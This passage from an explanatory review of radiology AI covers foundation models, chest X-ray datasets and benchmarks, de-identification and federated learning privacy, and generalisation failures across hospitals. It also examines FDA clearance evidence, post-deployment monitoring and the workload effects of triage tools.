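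Langlotz argued for this approach in a 2026 seminar, which Healthcare Innovation reported in *How Foundation Models Could Transform Radiology AI*. He said the cost of expert labels limited the field from 2012 to 2020, but data sets can now grow because "we don't need labels". He expects the greatest value in rare diseases, where examples are few, and said a foundation model would give better accuracy with less labelled data. His group is preparing to train one on about 1.8 petabytes (1.8 million gigabytes) of images. It has also found that removing redundant examinations can cut the training data by about two-thirds with no loss of accuracy.

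The argument about rare diseases is plausible, but Langlotz builds these models, and the article gives no figures for how many labels they save. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging*, also expect that foundation models can be adapted with few annotations. They warn that defects or biases in a foundation model may carry over into the tools built on it.

Some data sets still rely on expert labour. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), with Langlotz as senior author, asked 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to explain their reasoning aloud while tracing the relevant parts of a chest X-ray with a cursor. They recorded 103,592 explanations averaging 6.9 minutes each, or nearly 12,000 hours of work. According to Sharma and colleagues, models trained on these recordings classified diseases more accurately and were better at expressing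 uncertainty. The human explanations were also more accurate than those written by leading AI models.

In a less encouraging direct comparison, models adapted to medicine had almost no advantage over general-purpose ones. *CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that accept both images and text, using 10,400 questions about 2,100 chest X-rays. Five of the models were adapted to medicine, and the others included GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions began with whether an abnormality was present, then moved to whether an outline drawn around it was accurate, how to correct a bad outline, and where and how extensive the abnormality was. Most models did adequately on the first question and much worse on the later ones.

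Choi and colleagues suspect that medical training mostly taught the models the wording of medical text. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the medical models were also generally smaller. It also doesn't test Langlotz's main claim, because the models answered questions without further training on each disease. A direct test would be to adapt a medical and a general model of the same size to, say, 50 labelled cases of a rare disease and compare their results on new patients.

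Another option is a specialist model, built for a single task. *Super-Generalist* (2026), which proposes a way to combine specialist and generalist medical models, describes existing generalist models as still worse than specialist ones at finding and outlining small details. A hospital that wants software to measure one kind of tumour may therefore still do best with a specialist model and the annotations needed to train it.

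### Removing a patient's identity

De-identification usually starts with the file's header. In DICOM, the usual format for medical images, the header can hold the patient's name, date of birth and hospital number, the date of the scan, and notes typed by staff. Software deletes some fields and replaces others. It might swap the hospital number for a random code and move all of one patient's dates by the same number of days, so that researchers can still see that two scans were six weeks apart. The typed notes are harder to de-identify because a name can appear anywhere in them.

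Cleaning the header does not remove text in the picture, such as the patient's name that ultrasound machines often write in a corner. Software can look for letters and black them out, but it may miss faint text or cover a useful measurement.

In *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (2019), Schwarz and colleagues tested how easily 84 volunteers could be identified from MRI scans of their heads. They reconstructed each volunteer's face from the scan and gave the reconstructions to commercial face-recognition software, along with ordinary photographs. The software ranked the correct scan first for 70 volunteers (83%) and in the top five for 80 (95%).

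Finding one person among 84 is much easier than finding one among millions, and an attacker would need a photograph of the right person. But the attack used software that anyone could buy, and a match would link a name to everything else in the research file. Researchers can blur or cut away the face before sharing a scan, though this makes the scan less useful for studying the eyes, sinuses or jaw.

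### Shared archives

NIBIB, which hosted the 2018 workshop, supported the launch of the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) during the COVID-19 pandemic. Langlotz is one of MIDRC's principal investigators. According to Healthcare Innovation, MIDRC combines images from multiple sources because models trained on limited data often perform poorly at other institutions.

The National Cancer Institute's Imaging Data Commons opened in 2020 and holds images of cancer. Fedorov, Longabaugh and colleagues gave its size as over 67 terabytes, including older versions of the data, in *National Cancer Institute Imaging Data Commons* (2023). Anyone can download the images, and most of the collections allow commercial use. Contributors must first remove patients' identities, show that the data have scientific value, for example through a peer-reviewed article, and accept public release under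 a permissive licence. Unless an approved organisation de-identified the data, they must also document the method used and a plan in case identifying information turns up. If that happens, the archive can withdraw the files, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

The archive also keeps each version of its data, so researchers can identify the exact files they used, and others can repeat the analysis or test another model on the same files.

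A data set alone cannot show whether its patients resemble patients elsewhere. In 2019 a model trained on CheXpert outperformed all three radiologists it was compared with on three of five findings, but the training and test patients all came from Stanford. More Stanford images would have made the estimate of the model's performance more precise only for Stanford. The same limit applies to CheXthought, whose readers worked in 71 countries but looked at X-rays from CheXpert. Combining images from many hospitals helps, though the hospitals able to prepare and donate images may differ from those that cannot.

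### Training without moving the images

Federated learning could bring in hospitals that are unwilling or legally unable to release images. Suppose that one of the model's adjustable numbers is 0.500 at the start of a round, and that three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images. After training, they send back changes to that number of +0.020, −0.010 and +0.040. The central server averages the changes in proportion to the number of images:

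0.6 × 0.020 + 0.3 × (−0.010) + 0.1 × 0.040 = 0.013

The number becomes 0.513. The server does the same for every other number in the model before the next round.

Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, used this method at 20 institutions. Their model used a patient's chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen the patient would need. Its average AUROC across the institutions was 16% higher than that of models trained at single sites. This is good evidence that hospitals gain from training together, but it doesn't show that federated training matches training on pooled images, which was not part of this comparison.

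*Clinical AI in Radiology*, a review, describes federated learning as a way to collaborate while preserving privacy. Keeping the images in the hospital does help, but the changes to the model can still reveal information about them. Take a very simple model that multiplies each pixel x by an adjustable number w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p. If a hospital trains it for one step on one image labelled "present", the changes are

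change in w = r(1 − p)x, and change in b = r(1 − p)

where r is the size of the training step. Anyone who sees both changes can divide the first by the second and recover x, the exact brightness of the pixel. Repeating this for every w reproduces the patient's image.

Such a reconstruction is far harder in practice, though not ruled out, because real networks have many layers and hospitals average the changes over many images. Hospitals can encrypt their changes so that the server can read only the total, or add random noise before sending them. More noise protects patients better but makes the model less accurate, and accuracy is likely to fall most for rare diseases, where all the information comes from a few patients.

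## The companion report on clinical use, and evidence from hospitals

New methods and data sets help patients only if hospitals can use the resulting tools safely. Bibb Allen's translational report, which Langlotz co-wrote, dealt with safe use in hospitals. The *Journal of the American College of Radiology* published it online in May 2019 as *A Road Map for Translational Research on Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*.

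### Four priorities for clinical use

Allen and colleagues observed that AI research was advancing quickly but reaching routine care more slowly. In the ACR's release on Newswise (2019), Allen said that a tool must be useful, safe, effective and easy to fit into radiologists' work before hospitals can use it routinely. Researchers often test only whether a model is accurate on stored images.

Allen and colleagues' first priority was structured use cases, which are machine-readable specifications of clinical problems for AI. The second was data sharing, so that developers could train and test models on more varied patients and make them more general and less biased. They also wanted tools for validating models and for monitoring their performance once hospitals were using them. They asked for standards and common data elements (agreed names and formats for each piece of information) so that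 AI tools could exchange results with a hospital's other systems.

According to Physics World, Allen and colleagues wanted use cases to "go beyond narratives and flowcharts". Each would specify standard inputs, the clinical guideline to apply, standard outputs and the data to collect in use. A use case for measuring lung nodules on CT might look like this:

| Part | Possible specification |
|---|---|
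| Inputs | A chest CT of an adult, with slices no thicker than 2 mm |
| Guideline | Lung-RADS, the ACR's rules for following up nodules found in lung-cancer screening |
| Outputs | Each nodule's position, its diameter in millimetres and whether it is solid, all in standard codes |
| Data collected in use | Scanner manufacturer, scan settings, the patient's age and sex, and the radiologist's own measurement |

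The guideline determines what the software's output has to contain. Under Lung-RADS, a solid 5 mm nodule on a first screening scan usually means another scan in a year, while a 7 mm nodule means another in six months. Software that reports only "nodule present" is little help in choosing the interval. If it sends "7 mm" in a standard format, the hospital's scheduling system can propose the six-month scan. Data collected in use might later show that the software measures nodules 1 mm too large on one manufacturer's scanners, which would bring some patients back six months early. Allen and colleagues wanted developers to use such findings to refine the software or the use case, and to inform regulators.

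The ACR now publishes a directory of use cases called Define-AI. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, recommends it as a starting point. The statement also says developers commonly make the mistake of building whatever the available data and technology allow instead of something clinicians need.

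### Why a model may fail at another hospital

A model may do worse at a new hospital because the patients are different. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, describes a fracture model that learned from younger patients and gave many more false alarms in older ones. All six models in the review did worse on outside data. Scanners and scan settings also affect an image's brightness, sharpness and noise. A model may also have learned a shortcut, such as using chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Changing the type of network may not help. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a comparison across four public X-ray collections in which no design was consistently robust to a change of data.

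The best-known early study of the problem appeared three months after the workshop. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from NIH's own hospital and from Mount Sinai in New York. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

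The higher figure was misleading. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, and a network could identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without examining the lungs, would have scored 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested their network on one hospital at a time, where this shortcut is useless, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The drop in Indiana probably reflects the loss of the shortcut more than any new difficulty in reading the X-rays. The Indiana estimate is rough, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

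They then built artificial training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the training hospitals' patients. When one hospital had ten times the other's rate, the network's score improved at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This complicates the case for data sharing, since a network trained on images from several hospitals can learn to recognise which hospital an image came from. Developers can reduce the risk by balancing disease rates across hospitals, and can detect the problem by reporting results for each hospital separately.

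In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One network's average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, possibly because the test labels there were more accurate.

In practice, though, software flags patients by comparing each one's score with a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom it flags. With thresholds set on NIH data, the same network's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) was 42.4% at NIH and 0.8% at Stanford, where it flagged one of 121 cases. Its AUROC for oedema at Stanford was still above 0.82.

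Both results are possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose patients with oedema score about 0.6, other patients score about 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. If images from a new scanner lower every score by 0.2, the order stays the same but the software flags nobody. The hospital could set a new threshold using its own labelled images, but it would first have to notice the problem.

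External validation, which tests a model on patients from other hospitals, would often reveal such failures. *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, a 2025 study, cites an estimate that only 6% to 13% of papers on AI in medical imaging include external validation. The study's model, which identifies causes of bleeding in the brain, had an accuracy of 0.79 on its original data but 0.65 on outside data. Doctors still did better with the model's help than without it.

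### What a positive result means

A model can keep the same accuracy at a new hospital and still give many more false alarms for each true one. Suppose that it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly leaves unflagged. Among 1,000 patients, the results depend on how common the disease is:

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
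|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 50% | 8% |

Half the alerts would be false at the first hospital and 11 of every 12 at the second, where a radiologist might reasonably start ignoring them.

*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested hChestXR on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), prevalence ranged from 4% to 33% across the hospitals, and the share of positive results that were correct ranged from 14% to 89%.

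Differences in prevalence can explain only part of that range. If the product had the same sensitivity and specificity everywhere, and 14% of its positive results were correct at a prevalence of 4%, about 66% would be correct at a prevalence of 33%. Its accuracy probably differed between hospitals too, although chance may have contributed. All the patients had also had a CT scan, so they were probably sicker than most people who have a chest X-ray. In ordinary use, a smaller share of positive results would probably be correct.

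### What authorisation requires

Allen and colleagues wanted validation and monitoring tools partly to make regulatory approval easier. Approval has not been much of an obstacle since. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,094 of the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology.

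Of those 1,430 devices, 1,376 came through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route does not require independent clinical data. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, examined the public summaries for 717 radiology devices. Manufacturers reported prospective testing for 5% and clinical testing for 29%. They reported testing with a human user for 8%, although most of these devices work alongside a person. The summaries may leave out some tests.

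Evidence about patients' health is scarcer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only three of 1,059 radiology devices to a registered trial. Across all specialties, just three devices had trials whose main outcome was something like death, serious illness or quality of life. These are minimum figures, because they found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed others. They also cite an analysis in which 6% of 950 AI devices had recalls, nearly half of them within a year of authorisation. A recall shows that a product had a problem, but the problem may not have harmed anyone.

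### Monitoring tools in use

Authorisation is little guide to how a device will perform at a particular hospital, so monitoring it in use is important. In late 2024 the American College of Radiology (ACR) launched Assess-AI, a national registry for monitoring the performance of AI tools. According to the ACR, it collects AI results along with patients' demographics, details of each examination and information from radiologists' reports. A hospital can track its own results over time and compare them with those of other hospitals.

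The registry's main purpose is to detect drift, a change in software's performance after installation. In *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*, Fornell reports that Christoph Wald of the ACR says AI does not necessarily work in a practice as it did in pre-market testing. New equipment, scan settings or patients can affect its performance. For example, software for detecting brain haemorrhage might flag 5% of head scans for a year, then 9% after the hospital buys a new scanner. If radiologists' reports describe haemorrhages as often as before, the extra alerts are probably false.

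Radiologists' reports are an imperfect check on the AI, because the radiologist may have seen its output before writing the report. If both miss a small haemorrhage, the registry will record that they agreed. Later scans, operations or biopsies would be a more independent check, but most patients with a negative result never have them.

Professional societies and hospitals are putting more effort into monitoring AI tools. In 2026 the ACR approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which includes guidance on implementing and monitoring tools, according to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026). Twelve US health systems, which care for nearly 20 million patients a year, have formed a consortium with the AI company Aidoc to share evidence from clinical use, according to Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium*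 (2026). Aidoc has a commercial interest in the findings.

Data from so many patients could reveal rare harms that no laboratory study would detect, and show whether radiologists use the tools. It is much harder to tell from such data whether a tool caused an improvement. If a hospital installs triage software in January and radiologists are reading urgent scans ten minutes sooner by June, the software may be the reason, but the hospital may also have hired two more radiologists in March. Separating these effects requires a comparison group, such as similar hospitals without the software or, better, patients assigned at random.

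### Trials, and radiologists' time

Sweden's MASAI trial had such a group. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In results published in 2025, screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Because the assignment was random, the AI very likely caused both differences. Finding more cancers does not by itself show that women live longer, since some of those cancers might never have caused illness.

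The saving in MASAI contrasts with Langlotz's view of similar tools. In *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, July 2026), he says "detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down", because radiologists have to check every detection to find the false ones.

Studies of software that detects brain haemorrhage support him on the number of false alerts. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a 2025 meta-analysis, estimates that 40% to 50% of alerts are false when hospitals use the software on unselected emergency patients. The number also depends on the product. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a 2025 prospective study at several centres, compared three AI services in routine use. The most sensitive one had significantly lower specificity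 than the other two, so it gave more false alarms.

The meta-analysis nevertheless describes the burden as manageable, because an alert brings a scan to a radiologist's attention sooner. That could shorten the wait for a patient who is bleeding. In a typical emergency department, fewer than 2% of scans without an alert contain a haemorrhage, though those patients might wait longer.

However, moving a scan up the queue does not reduce the number of scans a radiologist has to read, and each false alert adds a check. Triage can therefore help patients while slowing radiologists down. MASAI saved work because two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, and the trial used AI to send lower-risk ones to a single reader. Hospitals where only one radiologist reads each scan cannot save work this way.

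Direct evidence on whether haemorrhage-detection software saves time is still weak. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, from July 2026, was a retrospective study of patients at one hospital, 62.7% of whom had a haemorrhage. With so many true cases, false alerts would take up far less of a radiologist's time than in an ordinary emergency department. The study also did not prospectively evaluate treatment delays.

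Langlotz sees more potential for saving time in tools that draft reports, because radiologists no longer start with a blank page. Rad AI, which sells such a tool, says it saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. Radiologists also have to check the drafts for errors, and the company's own figure is weak evidence that the net saving is that large.

### Tools that do not work together

Radiologists may lose time switching between AI tools when their hospital buys several. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist opening a chest CT with a suspected nodule. One tool puts its findings in the image archive, another posts a risk score in its own worklist, and a third requires a separate login. The three tools also use different definitions of "urgent".

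Allen and colleagues hoped to prevent this kind of problem with their fourth priority. The article's main source, Lior Eshel, founded a company that sells a platform for combining such tools, so he has a reason to emphasise the difficulty. But Brady and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field lacked widely accepted standards for integrating AI, and warned that more interfaces could make radiologists less willing to use it. Neither source measures how many hospitals are affected.

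The product that Basar and colleagues tested, for example, sends its results to the image archive as pictures or PDF files with preset text, and it provides no validated measurements of lesion size. A radiologist can read these files, but a scheduling system could not use them to choose a follow-up date based on a nodule's diameter.

A common file format would solve only part of the problem, because developers also need to agree on what each term means. Otherwise, two tools could send the same code for "urgent" when it means "within ten minutes" in one and "today" in the other.
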